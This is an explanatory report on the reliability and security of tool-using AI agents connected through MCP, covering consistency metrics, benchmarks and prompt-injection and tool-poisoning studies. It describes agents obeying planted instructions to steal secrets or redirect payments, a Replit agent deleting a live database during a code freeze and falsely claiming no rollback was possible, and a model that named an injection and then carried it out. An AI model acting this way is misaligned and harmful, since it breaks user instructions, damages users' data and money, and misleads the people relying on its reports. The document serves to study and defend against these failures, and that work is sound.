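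A transaction avoids some of these problems by making a group of changes take effect together or not at all. MCP's tool guidance mentions that a server can use a handle to keep a database transaction open between calls. The agent could then inspect its changes before making them permanent. But other users may have to wait for the same records while the model generates its next response. A transaction in one database also can't undo a payment or an email sent through another server.

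A dry run shows what an action would do without doing it. Munjal recommends returning a list of proposed changes and then applying exactly that list. For the invoice, the bank could return the payee, the account and the remaining balance before sending any money. If the balance changes before the assistant goes ahead, the bank should reject the old plan and prepare a new one. A dry run takes at least one extra call, which seems worthwhile for a payment but excessive for an email search.

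The order of steps can also help. The assistant should wait until the bank reports the payment as sent before telling Northgate by email that the bill is paid, because a sent email is harder to correct than a draft.

The Replit incident that Rabanser and colleagues list shows why recovery shouldn't depend on the agent. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the software community SaaStr, was building an application with Replit's AI agent. He had declared a code freeze, an instruction to make no further changes, but the agent deleted his live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives. It then told him that a rollback was impossible, but he tried one anyway and recovered the data.

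The deletion was reversible, but Lemkin could have lost the data if he had believed the agent. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, responded by announcing automatic separation of development and live databases. With that separation, an agent working on the development copy can't delete customers' records, even if it ignores a code freeze. Backups give similar protection if the agent's credentials don't allow it to delete them.

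## How consistently do agents complete tool tasks?

Backups limit the damage from a bad step, but an agent that often needs them isn't much use. Long tasks are the hardest to get right because every step is another chance to fail. If each step succeeds independently with probability p, an agent gets all n steps right with probability pⁿ. Over 20 steps, an agent that is right 99% of the time per step finishes 82% of its tasks without an error, while one that is right 95% of the time finishes only 36%.

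This calculation assumes that a single error ruins the task, but agents can catch errors and try again. Suppose the agent errs on 5% of steps, a check catches 80% of those errors before they take effect, and one retry succeeds 95% of the time. The share of steps that still go wrong is

0.05 × 0.2 + 0.05 × 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.012,

and the agent now completes 0.988²⁰ ≈ 79% of its tasks, more than double the original 36%. The check has to run before the step takes effect, though. Noticing a wrong account number after the bank has sent the money doesn't rescue the payment.

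Steps are also rarely independent. If the invoice assistant opens the wrong email first, it can do everything else perfectly and still pay the wrong bill. Errors can also cluster in a few tasks. If 5% of steps went wrong, all in one task out of every 20, the agent would complete 95% of its tasks. Rabanser and colleagues list how errors build up over long tasks as an open research question. Measuring how often an agent finishes a task therefore requires running the whole task, preferably more than once.

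### Succeeding every time

Two agents can both succeed in 60% of their runs on a set of ten tasks but differ in consistency. One might always solve the same six tasks and never the other four, while the other solves each task with probability 0.6. This difference shows up in pass^k, the probability that an agent succeeds at a task in all of k independent runs, averaged over the tasks.

| Agent | Average success | pass^8 | pass@8 |
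|---|---|---|---|
| Always solves the same six tasks | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Solves each task with probability 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.6⁸ ≈ 0.017 | 1 − 0.4⁸ ≈ 0.999 |

The last column gives pass@k, the probability that at least one of k runs succeeds, for k = 8. This measure suits work that software can check, such as writing a program that must pass a set of tests, because a developer can keep whichever attempt works. It is a poor fit for tasks such as sending payments, where every attempt takes effect.

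These two agents are the extremes. If runs are independent, any agent with an average success rate of a has a pass^k between aᵏ and a. An average of 60% is therefore compatible with almost any level of consistency, whereas an agent that averages 99.9% must have a pass^8 of at least 99.2%.

To estimate pass^k, a tester runs each task n times, where n is at least k, and counts the successes, c. The estimate for that task is

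C(c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The formula gives the share of all possible groups of k runs in which every run succeeded. For instance, an agent that succeeds in four of five runs has an estimated pass^2 of 6/10 = 0.60. Simply squaring its success rate would give 0.64, which is too high on average because random luck in the five runs inflates the square.

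### τ-bench and its successors

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) introduced pass^k along with a test of customer-service agents. A second language model plays the customer. The agent has to follow a written company policy while it talks to the customer and calls tools that read or change a database. At the end, software compares the database with its expected state. The benchmark has 115 shopping tasks and 50 airline tasks, each written so that only one outcome is correct under the policy (*MUA-RL*, 2025).

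In 2024 even the best agents, including one built on GPT-4o, succeeded on fewer than half of the tasks. In the shopping tasks, pass^8 was below 25%. Some of that inconsistency may have come from the simulated customer, since *How Can Input Reformulation Improve Tool Usage Accuracy* (2025) points out that its behavior also varies between runs. The customer might give an order number at once in one run and only when asked in the next. Real customers also vary in this way.

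τ²-bench, the main successor, adds telephone support tasks in which the customer can call tools as well. The agent might have to talk a customer through changing a setting that only the customer can reach. The pass^k measure has also spread to other tests. Gupta extended it to a "reliability surface", R(k, ε, λ), which shows how the chance of k successes changes as testers reword the request more heavily (ε) and inject more tool faults (λ).

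Scores have risen a long way since 2024. The *τ²-Bench Airline leaderboard* lists Claude Fable 5 first at 79.9%, and the next five models, including Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 4 Argon, are all within 1.2 points of it. Their prices range from about 3 cents a task for Ling 3.1 Flash to 92 cents for Claude Fable 5. The scores may be so close because the models share a weakness or because some of the unsolved tasks are faulty. The scores are also averages, which makes them a poor measure of consistency. An agent that averages 79% could have a pass^8, the chance of completing a task on all eight attempts, anywhere from 15% to 79%.

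### Measuring reliability apart from accuracy

Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton tried to measure reliability separately from accuracy, the share of tasks an agent gets right. They tested 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between March 2024 and May 2026. One benchmark was GAIA, a set of 165 questions with short factual answers that an agent finds by browsing the web, reading files and running code. The other was the airline part of τ-bench, where they used only 26 of the 50 tasks because other researchers had found errors in the rest.

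Each agent attempted every task five times. Where a model allowed it, the researchers set the temperature to zero, which makes the model pick its most probable token each time. Any remaining variation had to come from other sources, such as rounding differences on busy servers. The researchers then reworded each task five ways, changed the format of the data and tools, and made some tool calls fail. After each task, the agent rated its confidence from 0 to 100, and another language model checked whether the agent had broken any rules.

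Three of their four dimensions feed into an overall score, and each is a number from 0 to 1:

| Dimension | Question | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Does the agent behave the same way each time? | Average of the scores for outcomes, paths and resources |
| Robustness | Does it cope with changed conditions? | Accuracy under the change ÷ normal accuracy, capped at 1, averaged over three kinds of change |
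| Predictability | Does its confidence match its results? | 1 − average of (c − y)², where c is its confidence and y is 1 for success and 0 for failure |

The overall reliability score is the plain average of the three. The fourth dimension is the safety score described earlier, which stays separate.

For consistency of outcomes, a task with an observed success rate p̂ scores

(2p̂ − 1)².

An agent that succeeds at a task in all five runs scores 1 for consistency, while four successes score 0.36 and three score 0.04. An earlier version of the formula mistakenly gave zero to every task with mixed results, which four readers spotted, according to Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the study's website. Path consistency measures how similar the runs are in their mix of actions and the order of those actions. Resource consistency is e⁻ᵛ, where v is the average spread in the use of resources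 such as time and money, relative to the mean. If resource use typically varied by 20%, the score would be e^(−0.2) ≈ 0.82.

Averaged over both benchmarks, accuracy ranged from 16.7% to 80.0%, while overall reliability ranged only from 0.69 to 0.87. The most accurate agent came third for reliability. Two agents tied at 0.76 for reliability even though one got 46.7% of its tasks right and the other 27.6%, so a reliability of 0.76 does not mean success on 76% of tasks.

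The following scores for individual models come from Princeton's *Provider* page for Google and Princeton's *Agent* page for GPT-5.5. Accuracy is in per cent.

| Model | τ-bench accuracy | τ-bench consistency | τ-bench reliability | GAIA accuracy | GAIA consistency | GAIA reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 59.0 | 0.75 | 0.72 | 46.7 | 0.70 | 0.74 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 71.8 | 0.74 | 0.81 | 52.5 | 0.72 | 0.78 |
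| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82.1 | 0.81 | 0.86 | 76.2 | 0.76 | 0.82 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 80.8 | 0.78 | 0.86 | 79.2 | 0.75 | 0.84 |
| GPT-5.5 | 79.5 | 0.84 | 0.89 | 62.8 | 0.61 | 0.79 |

Agents chose similar kinds of actions from run to run but varied the order. On GAIA, for example, Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 0.82 for the consistency of its mix of actions and 0.61 for the consistency of their sequence. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models can solve a task in more ways, so their runs can vary more.

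On GAIA, Gemini 2.5 Flash kept 97% of its accuracy when some tool calls failed but only 69% when the questions were reworded in casual language with typos and abbreviations. The tool-failure test was fairly mild, though. In the published pseudocode, the test software injects faults into 20% of calls but then retries those calls itself up to three times, so the agent sees only about 2% of calls fail.

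Safety violations became less common in newer models, but wrong charges and refunds were still the most frequent kind on τ-bench, which is a concern for an assistant that pays bills. Princeton's *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* gives a compliance score of 0.936, meaning the agent broke at least one rule in about 6% of runs.

### Has reliability really lagged behind accuracy?

Rabanser and colleagues mainly found that reliability improved only slightly over two years in which accuracy rose rapidly. *What makes AI Agents Reliable?*, a blog post by the software company causaLens, quotes their preprint's figures for GAIA, where accuracy rose by about 0.21 a year and reliability by 0.03. Those figures predate both the corrected formula and the fixes that stopped agents from finding GAIA's answers in their own files or online.

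The two slopes aren't directly comparable, even though both measures run from 0 to 1, because reliability has much less room to rise. An agent that gets nearly everything wrong can still score 0.7 for reliability. A fairer comparison is how much of the gap to a perfect score newer models closed on each measure. The table below makes this comparison between newer models and their predecessors, using the scores above and those in Princeton's *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*. The shortfall is 1 minus the reliability score.

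| Older and newer model | Benchmark | Fall in failures | Fall in reliability shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro to 3.1 Pro | GAIA | 50% | 18% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash to 3.5 Flash | GAIA | 61% | 38% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro to 3.1 Pro | τ-bench | 37% | 26% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash to 3.5 Flash | τ-bench | 53% | 50% |
| GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.5 | τ-bench | 48% | 42% |

Reliability still lags in every row. But on τ-bench, where agents work with a fixed set of tools and rules, two of the three gaps are small enough to be noise in a test with 26 tasks. The gap is much clearer on GAIA's open-ended questions.

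An agent that fails consistently also gets a high outcome score. Princeton's *Claude 3 Haiku on τ-bench (airline, clean)* shows a model with 20.5% accuracy and an outcome consistency of 0.76, close to the 0.79 of Gemini 3.1 Pro, which solved four times as many tasks. Progress on hard tasks can even lower the score. If a better model solves a task in four runs out of five that its predecessor always failed, the outcome score for that task falls from 1 to 0.36. pass^k doesn't have this problem because consistent failure doesn't raise it.

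The index's predictability score can rise even when models get no better at predicting their own failures. An agent that always claims 100% confidence gets a score exactly equal to its accuracy, so the score tends to rise as models become more accurate. On GAIA, predictability rose by 0.07 between Gemini 2.5 Pro and 3.1 Pro, more than consistency (0.04) or robustness (0.03).

A narrower result is more worrying than the overall index. Discrimination is the chance that an agent is more confident about a task it got right than about one it got wrong, and guessing would give 0.5. On GAIA it fell from 0.77 for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 0.57 for Gemini 3.5 Flash. The newer model makes far fewer mistakes, but its confidence gives little clue to which answers they are. An invoice assistant with the same weakness couldn't be trusted to decide for itself when to check with the user. (The trend isn't universal.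 On τ-bench, discrimination rose from 0.57 for GPT-5.2 to 0.72 for GPT-5.5.)

The final version of the Princeton study adds four models from 2026, and their reliability gains still mostly lagged their accuracy gains. All four were noticeably more accurate than earlier models, with small reliability gains on τ-bench, but GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors on GAIA. The study doesn't include Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 or Gemini 4 Argon, so it's unclear whether the lag persists in the current generation.

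Rabanser and colleagues argue that current agents are too inaccurate for accuracy alone to guarantee consistency, though they accept that a perfectly accurate agent would also be perfectly consistent. At 80% accuracy, it matters a great deal whether the same fifth of the tasks fails every time, because a developer can block or hand over tasks that always fail but can't do much about failures that change from run to run.

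### Where repeated runs diverge

In *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, Yagubyan (2026) looked more closely at what changes between runs. Six models, now old, each attempted 19 office tasks ten times, for 1,140 runs in all. The tasks included finding a contact, booking a meeting and valuing stock. The ten simulated tools always returned the same output for the same input, so any differences between runs had to come from the model. Yagubyan set the temperature to 1, a common default, rather than the zero used at Princeton.

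One score compares the sequence of tool names in each pair of runs. It counts the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one sequence into the other, divides by the length of the longer one, and subtracts the result from 1. For example, search-read-pay and search-read-read-pay score 0.75. A second score compares the arguments of two calls, dividing the number of field values they share by the number of distinct field values across both. The averages were 0.87 for tool sequences and 0.69 for arguments, so the agents mostly called the same tools in the same order but varied more in the arguments they passed.

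An earlier study by Mehta and colleagues, which Yagubyan cites, found that ReAct agents produced 2.0 to 4.2 distinct action sequences per ten runs on HotpotQA. The models Yagubyan tested averaged between 1.6 and 3.3 sequences per task, and the open model Llama 3.3 70B varied the most. Vague requests such as "Help me prepare for my meetings tomorrow" lowered the argument score from 0.72 to 0.52. The choice of model had no statistically significant effect on that score, so clarifying the request may improve consistency more than switching models.

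Of the pairs of runs that diverged, 60% first did so within the first two steps. Yagubyan concludes that a monitor could catch most variation by comparing the first two calls with a reference run. However, even the hard tasks needed only three calls on average, so there were few later steps at which runs could diverge. Such a monitor would also miss variation in the invoice assistant's payment, which is its third call, after it searches for and reads an email.

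Divergence between runs predicted failure to some extent. Yagubyan split the combinations of model and task by how similar their tool sequences were across runs. The more consistent half succeeded 90.2% of the time and the less consistent half 61.2%. The correlation was modest (r = 0.32), so consistency accounted for about a tenth of the variation in success. Some of that may reflect difficulty, since a hard or vague task can make an agent both less consistent and less successful. The scoring also creates part of the correlation, because a run that skips a required tool counts as wrong and has a different sequence from the runs that use it. The result is therefore stronger evidence for checking varied runs more closely than for concluding that variation causes failure.

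### When different paths are harmless

Differences in arguments didn't predict failure in Yagubyan's data, and the paper calls them benign. Many of them are, as when one search is for "Alice" and another for "alice" and both find the same contact. But the score gives every field equal weight. Two payment calls that differ only in whether the reference is "2291" or "Invoice 2291" share four of six field values and score 0.67. Two calls that differ only in the account number also score 0.67, even though one of them could send the money to a thief.

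Similarly, only some steps need to happen in a fixed order. The invoice assistant can check the calendar before or after it reads Northgate's email, because neither step changes anything. But it has to make the payment before it emails Northgate to say it has paid, even though the final state may look the same in either order. Some variety is even useful, because an agent that knows several ways to find an invoice can still find it when one search returns nothing.

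An agent can reach the right final state in an unacceptable way. Rabanser and colleagues describe an airline agent that correctly changes a booking but skips the identity check because the caller volunteered a booking reference. The caller was the real customer, but someone who had guessed the reference could have changed the booking the same way.

A test for the invoice assistant should therefore let it search and read in any order, but require it to compare the account with the approved list before it pays, pay exactly once, and tell Northgate only after the bank reports the payment as sent. The wording of its final message is a poor criterion, because in Yagubyan's runs fewer than 5% of final messages matched exactly, even when the tool calls were identical.

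Such a test also needs far more than five runs. An agent that succeeds 60% of the time will pass five runs in a row about 8% of the time. To show with 95% confidence that the true success rate is at least 99%, a tester needs about 300 independent runs with no failures.

A test result applies only to the setup tested. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal et al., 2026) proposes that banks certify each deployed agent separately, with its particular model version, tools, credentials and controls. An agent that fell below a minimum safety standard would get no certificate, however good its average performance. A new model or an extra tool could void the certificate, and the bank would then have to repeat some or all of the tests.

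## How can text from a tool redirect an agent?

Connecting another tool to an agent adds a new function, but it also adds text to the model's context, and an attacker may have written that text. The attacker could send the user a forged email, but may not need to write to the user, because MCP servers can also supply text through their tools' definitions, the data a host loads and ready-made prompts.

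### Where outside text enters

| Entry point | Who writes the text | When it reaches the model | Risk in the invoice example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool description | The server's developer | Before the model chooses a tool | A currency converter's description contains instructions about payments |
| Schema field | The server's developer | With the description | A field calls for private details that the tool doesn't need |
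| Result | The server, or anyone whose text it passes on | After a call | An email tries to change the payee |
| Resource | The server, or anyone who can edit the data | When the host or model loads it | A supplier edits a shared list of payees |
| Prompt template | The server's developer | When the user picks the command | `/pay_invoice` includes a step the user didn't ask for |

In *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks*, Shaikh and Montaruli (2026) match the first three routes to stages of an agent's work. Descriptions affect planning, schema fields affect how the model fills in arguments, and results affect what it does next. A description enters the context as soon as the host loads the server's tools, so its text can affect a task in which the agent never calls that tool, whereas text in a result can affect the agent only after the call.

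A trustworthy mail server can still deliver an attacker's email, because it passes on what other people write. A malicious tool description usually comes from the server's developer or from someone who has taken over the server. Choosing servers carefully therefore reduces the risk from tool descriptions but does little about malicious text in emails.

### Tool poisoning and its variants

Invariant Labs' *MCP Security Notification* (2025) introduced the term tool poisoning for malicious instructions in a tool's description that the model reads but the user normally doesn't see. Researchers now also use the term for instructions in schemas and results. In its first experiment, the security company connected the coding agent Cursor to a server with a tool for adding two numbers. When the user asked for a sum, the agent read a private login key and a file that can hold passwords for other services,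 then passed their contents to the server in an extra argument. Cursor asked the user to approve the call, but its dialog didn't show the full argument.

A server can also change a tool after the user has approved it, which security researchers call a rug pull. For example, a user might read the currency converter's description, find nothing wrong and connect the server. A week later, the server could return a different description under the same name. Clients routinely fetch tool lists again, so the new text can enter the context without the user approving it.

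When an agent is connected to several servers, text from one can change how the agent uses another's tools, which is known as shadowing. In Invariant Labs' second experiment, a trusted server offered a tool for sending email, and the malicious server again offered only a tool for addition. The agent sent every email to the attacker, even when the user had named a different recipient. Only the trusted email tool appeared in the log. MCP's separation of servers doesn't prevent this, because the model's context contains the tool descriptions from all of them.

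Willison (2025) connects both variants to the confused deputy, an older security problem in which a program misuses its legitimate authority on behalf of someone who lacks that authority. The thief in the invoice example can't log in to the user's bank, but the assistant can. If the thief's text leads the assistant to make a payment, the bank receives a well-formed call with the user's credentials, so a check of the caller's identity will pass.

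Applications do little to help users notice tool text that could redirect an agent. *Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection* (Huang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared seven MCP clients and found that five didn't check tool descriptions before passing them to the model. Some clients show descriptions during setup, but users typically don't see the full text while the agent is working.

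### The lethal trifecta

Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, names three capabilities that together let an attacker steal data: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate with the outside world. An attacker who controls some of the untrusted content can use it to make the agent read the private data and send it out. The invoice assistant has all three:

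| Tool | Private data | Untrusted content | Way out |
|---|---|---|---|
| `search_email` | Yes | Yes | No |
| `read_email` | Yes | Yes | No |
| `send_email` | No | No | Yes |
| `create_event` | No | No | If other people can see the calendar |
| `send_payment` | No | No | Yes, through the `reference` field |

Even without `send_email`, the agent could still leak private email through the payment reference. A reviewer who looked only at the bank's server might miss this, since a reference field is harmless in an agent that never reads private email. A post on the Model Context Protocol blog describes the risk as "a property of the session, not of any single server". It cites a demonstration that combined a malicious calendar event, a calendar server and a tool that runs code on the user's computer. Tool annotations could help a host notice dangerous combinations, but a malicious server can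 mislabel its tools.

The trifecta describes data theft, but other harms require fewer conditions. The user could lose £480 just because the assistant reads untrusted text and can make payments. Blocking every route by which private data could leave wouldn't prevent that.

### Attacks on real products

The best-documented cases come from security researchers testing products that people use. In 2025, researchers showed how to exploit GitHub's official MCP server, which gave an agent access to its users' code. An attacker could write instructions in a public issue (a message on a project's discussion page), which the agent might later read. The agent could then search the user's private repositories and publish what it found in a pull request (a proposed change to a project). This server alone supplied all three parts of the trifecta.

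Willison lists attacks of this kind on 17 products, including ChatGPT, Microsoft 365 Copilot and GitHub's server, and reports that vendors promptly fixed almost all of them. The fixes usually closed the route through which data left. That stops the demonstrated theft, but the model may still follow the planted instructions, and a user who connects another tool may open a new route.

Later in 2025 the security company PromptArmor demonstrated an attack on Antigravity, Google's coding application. According to Willison (2025), a web page disguised as a technical guide led the agent to collect passwords and code from the user's workspace. The agent then sent them out by opening a malicious site in its browser.

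A case from June 2026 went further, because the planted text led to the attacker's code running on developers' machines. Sentry collects error reports from applications, and anyone with an application's public identifier can submit one. *New “Agentjacking” Attacks Could Hijack AI Coding Agents* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that Tenet Security submitted false errors containing instructions. When a developer asked an agent to fix the open errors, the agent fetched the false ones through Sentry's MCP server and took the instructions for Sentry's own advice.

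Tenet confirmed the weakness in more than 100 real targets, and its attack succeeded 85% of the time across popular agents, including Claude Code, Cursor and Codex. The code ran with the developer's full privileges, so an attacker could have reached private source code and cloud accounts. Agents followed the planted text even when instructed to ignore untrusted data, and Muncaster mentions no fix. Neither the developer nor Sentry had to install anything malicious, so checking the server's tool descriptions wouldn't have revealed the attack.

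### How AgentDojo scores an attack

Such demonstrations show that an attack is possible, but researchers need many trials and a clear definition of success to estimate how often it works. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) introduced a widely used test with four simulated settings: an office workspace, the messaging service Slack, a travel agency and a bank. The first version had 97 user tasks and 27 attacker goals. Pairing every task with every goal in the same setting gave 629 security tests, and *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) reports a current total of over 900.

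One banking task closely resembles the invoice example. The user asks the agent to pay a bill stored in a file, while the attacker wants money sent to another account. The test proceeds as follows:

1. The software fills the bank account, files and other records with invented data.
2. It places the attacker's text where an outsider could plausibly have written it.
3. The agent receives the user's request and works with the tools.
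4. One program checks whether the agent completed the user's task, and another checks whether it achieved the attacker's goal.

These programs compare the accounts and files before and after the run. Debenedetti and colleagues avoided using a language model as the judge because the planted text might influence the judge too.

AgentDojo reports usefulness and security separately. Benign utility is the share of user tasks the agent completes when there is no attack. Utility under attack is the share of security tests in which it completes the user's task without harmful side effects. The targeted attack success rate is the share of security tests in which the attacker achieves their goal. Neither usefulness nor security is enough alone, because an agent that refuses every task would score perfectly on security and zero on usefulness.

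A low attack success rate can also mean that the model was too weak to carry out the attacker's instructions. In 2024 more capable models tended to be easier to attack, probably for this reason. AgentDojo therefore also gives the agent the attacker's goals as ordinary requests, to see whether it can achieve them. The all-or-nothing scoring can miss attacks that partly succeed. One travel goal required the agent to book an expensive hotel and email the user's personal details to the attacker. Agents often did only one of the two, and the official success rate was 0%.

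An attack's success also depends on where the attacker's text appears. In *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks*, Sakib, Haque and colleagues (2026) added an attacker-controlled tool to AgentDojo's four settings and tested 13 models. They put the same text in either the tool's results or its description. Against Gemini 3 Flash, attacks succeeded 8.8% of the time when the text was in the results and 74.6% when it was in the description. Against GPT-4.1, the rates were 54.9% and 6.8%, respectively.

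Of the 78 pairs of models, 35 (44.9%) changed order when the text moved from one route to the other. If the two rankings were unrelated, about half the pairs would change order, so a model's rank on one route barely predicted its rank on the other. A results-only test would have missed little absolute risk for most models (a median of 1.4 percentage points), but it would have missed most of Gemini 3 Flash's weakness.

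### Poisoned descriptions in MCPTox

*MCPTox* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) tested poisoned tool descriptions using 353 tools from 45 real MCP servers. In each of 1,348 cases, a model received a server's genuine tools, one added tool with a poisoned description, and a harmless user request. An attack succeeded if the model wrote a call that used one of the genuine tools for the attacker's purpose. Calls to the poisoned tool itself counted as failures, since a user might notice an unfamiliar tool. These calls made up 18.9% of the failed attacks, so the reported success rates leave out some cases in which the description did redirect the model.

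The attacks' average success rate over 20 model settings was 36.5%, and the highest was 72.8%, for OpenAI's o1-mini. No model explicitly refused in more than 3% of cases. When an attack failed, it was usually because the model ignored the planted text. Turning on written reasoning raised the success rate for the Qwen3 models, from 23.7% to 58.5% in the case of Qwen3-32B, perhaps because a model that reasons more carefully about its instructions also follows the attacker's more reliably.

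Attacks that changed an argument in a call the user had requested succeeded 46.7% of the time, more often than attacks that induced a separate harmful call. In the invoice example, the assistant would call `send_payment` as expected, for the right amount, but with the wrong account number. A log of only tool names would show nothing unusual.

When Wang and colleagues put attack texts written for tool results into tool descriptions, almost none worked. They concluded that descriptions need attacks written specifically for them. However, they tested this on only one model, Qwen3-8B, with and without reasoning. Sakib and colleagues' result for Gemini 3 Flash shows that the conclusion doesn't hold for every model.

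### Twelve frameworks and eighteen models

MCPTox records the tool call a model generates but doesn't run it. In a study that appeared in November 2026, Shaikh and Montaruli ran the tools and also tested whether an agent's framework makes a difference. A framework is a library of ready-made code for building agents, which usually includes the loop and the connection to MCP servers. The study covered 11 frameworks and, as a twelfth configuration, OpenAI's programming interface without a framework. Combining these with 18 models and 45 attack scenarios gave 9,720 runs.

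Each agent had access to a legitimate server, with tools for handling files and making web requests, and to a malicious one. A shared folder contained a planted secret. The agent received an ordinary request, while text from the malicious server was designed to make it send the secret to an address the researchers controlled. The researchers searched the agent's tool calls for that address or the secret, and checked the log of the server at that address to see what had arrived.

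Attacks succeeded in 2,113 of the 9,215 runs that produced a verdict, or 22.9%. The evidence falls into three tiers:

| Evidence | Runs | Share of successful attacks | Share of runs with a verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| The secret reached the researchers' server | 255 | 12.1% | 2.8% |
| A request reached the server without the secret | 487 | 23.0% | 5.3% |
| The agent made a call the attacker wanted, but no request arrived | 1,371 | 64.9% | 14.9% |

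The rate of actual theft is probably higher than 2.8%, though the headline figure does not measure it either. In 1,067 runs of the last tier, the agent called a tool on the malicious server that only recorded the call. A real attacker running that server would have received whatever the agent put in the arguments. Another 290 runs ended with the agent reading a planted file and sending nothing.

How often a successful manipulation leads to harm also depends on what the agents do next. In *Agent-Canary-Mas*, Liu, Gai and colleagues (2026) studied groups of agents that pass work to one another. Attacks often achieved their immediate aim in at least 90% of cases, but the share that then changed the task's outcome ranged from 7.1% to 100%. In their payment example, one agent accepts a misleading approval and prepares the payment, while a more careful one checks the approval and puts the payment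 on hold.

**Models.** The choice of model made by far the largest difference in the cross-framework study:

| Model | Successful attacks | Runs with a verdict | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 2 | 465 | 0.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8 | 530 | 1.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10 | 527 | 1.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 19 | 534 | 3.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 44 | 354 | 12.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 77 | 530 | 14.5% |
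| Mistral Large 3 | 233 | 533 | 43.7% |
| Amazon Nova Pro | 245 | 493 | 49.7% |

Anthropic's newer models resisted far better than its older ones, so more capable models are no longer necessarily more vulnerable. Mistral's newer model did worse, with the attack success rate rising from 21.6% for Mistral Large 2 to 43.7% for its successor. Shaikh and Montaruli think the most likely explanation is how much effort each company puts into training its models to resist.

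The figure for DeepSeek-R1 calls for caution because MCPTox reported an attack success rate of 70.9% for the same model. The two studies used different attacks and definitions of success. The later one also didn't measure how well agents did their tasks without an attack, so a model that often failed to use its tools would have looked safe.

**Frameworks.** Nine of the 12 configurations had average success rates between 23.4% and 26.1%, including the one without a framework, at 25.3%. None of the frameworks checked tool descriptions for instructions. The rate for Llama 4 Maverick, however, varied by 36.5 points across these nine configurations. The test code may have made the frameworks look more alike than they are. For five of them, the researchers merged the two servers' tool lists and kept the malicious tool when names clashed, because those frameworks would otherwise have failed or dropped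 one of the tools.

Two frameworks did better by accident. Pydantic AI (16.6%) does not allow two tools with the same name, which blocked the 14 scenarios where the malicious server copied a legitimate tool's name. Without the 250 affected runs, its rate would have been 25.0%, much like the others. AG2 (4.6%) rarely completed the outgoing calls the attacks needed, and no request from it reached the researchers' server. The model still wrote the malicious calls, so a change in how AG2 runs tools could remove the protection. The highest rate was 34.4%, for smolagents, which has the model write its actions as code.

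These results seem to conflict with Huang and colleagues' view that the client matters more than the model. Part of the difference is that they compared finished applications, which can have approval dialogs and other protections that a framework leaves to the developer. But six of their seven clients ran the same model, so their comparison can't show whether the client or the model matters more.

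### Whose job is it to stop this?

Shaikh and Montaruli sent five reports to four organisations before publication, and all five were rejected:

| Recipient | Reason for rejecting the report |
|---|---|
| Maintainers of the MCP development kit | The host should review tool calls |
| LangChain (two reports) | The library is meant to pass on what the server sends, and it was working as intended |
| Microsoft, for AutoGen | The attacker must already control the server, and the documentation describes MCP servers as trusted |
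| deepset, for Haystack | Users should vet outside servers as they would any other outside service |

deepset did agree to make the implications clearer in its documentation.

The vendors have a point, because a library can't easily tell a legitimate instruction in a description from a malicious one. A simple scanner the researchers wrote rejected only 20 of the 45 scenarios and flagged 9 of 125 harmless descriptions. But this argument doesn't cover a tool that changes after approval. A framework could store a fingerprint of each description and alert the user when it changes, without judging what the text means, but none of the tested frameworks did. Vetting a server before connecting it, as deepset suggests, also can't catch a change made afterward.

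### Why a rate of 0.4% is still a tendency

The two successful attacks on Claude Fable 5 show that the surrounding software did not make such attacks impossible. If a fraudulent message reached 100,000 assistants and worked 0.4% of the time, about 400 of them would follow it. An attacker can also try the same assistant repeatedly and needs only one success, so the relevant measure is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If attempts were independent, it would be 33% for 100 attempts and 87% for 500. Real attempts aren't independent, and a model that resists a message once will probably resist it again. But outcomes do vary between runs. Repeating the whole experiment moved the overall rate by only 0.1 percentage points, yet changed the verdict in 635 of the 9,720 runs.

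The scenarios also came from published techniques, so some models may have seen similar attacks in training. They were fixed and the same for every model, whereas a real attacker can write new text, test it against a particular model and keep whatever works. In AgentDojo's early experiments, choosing the most effective of four simple wordings for each task raised the success rate against GPT-4o by about 10 percentage points.

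A model can recognise an attack and still carry it out. In four of the ten successful attacks on Claude Sonnet 5, the model identified the text as a prompt injection and then made the tool call the attacker wanted. As with the thoughts in ReAct, nothing forces the model's next action to agree with what it has just written. Claude Opus 4.8 did much better, explicitly refusing 223 times and citing the poisoned description, but eight attacks still succeeded.

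The measured rates may not last either. Eight of the 18 model names in the study didn't specify a fixed version, so the provider could later serve a different model under the same name. According to Shaikh and Montaruli, no provider contractually guarantees resistance to injection.

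## What do approvals, annotations and authorisation secure?

Even the most resistant models sometimes follow planted instructions, so an application needs checks outside the model. In MCP, the host can ask the user to approve a call, use the server's annotations to decide which calls need approval, and present an access token showing that the user gave it access to the account. Each mechanism relies on a statement that could be false:

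| Mechanism | Statement | Who makes it | Who checks it | If it is false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval | "I want this call" | The user | Nobody (the host only waits for the click) | An unwanted payment goes through |
| Annotation | "This tool only reads data" | The server | Nobody, unless the host's developer reviews the tool | The host may skip the approval |
| Access token | "This client may use this account" | The bank's login service | The bank's MCP server | The server should reject the call |

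### What a user can judge before a call

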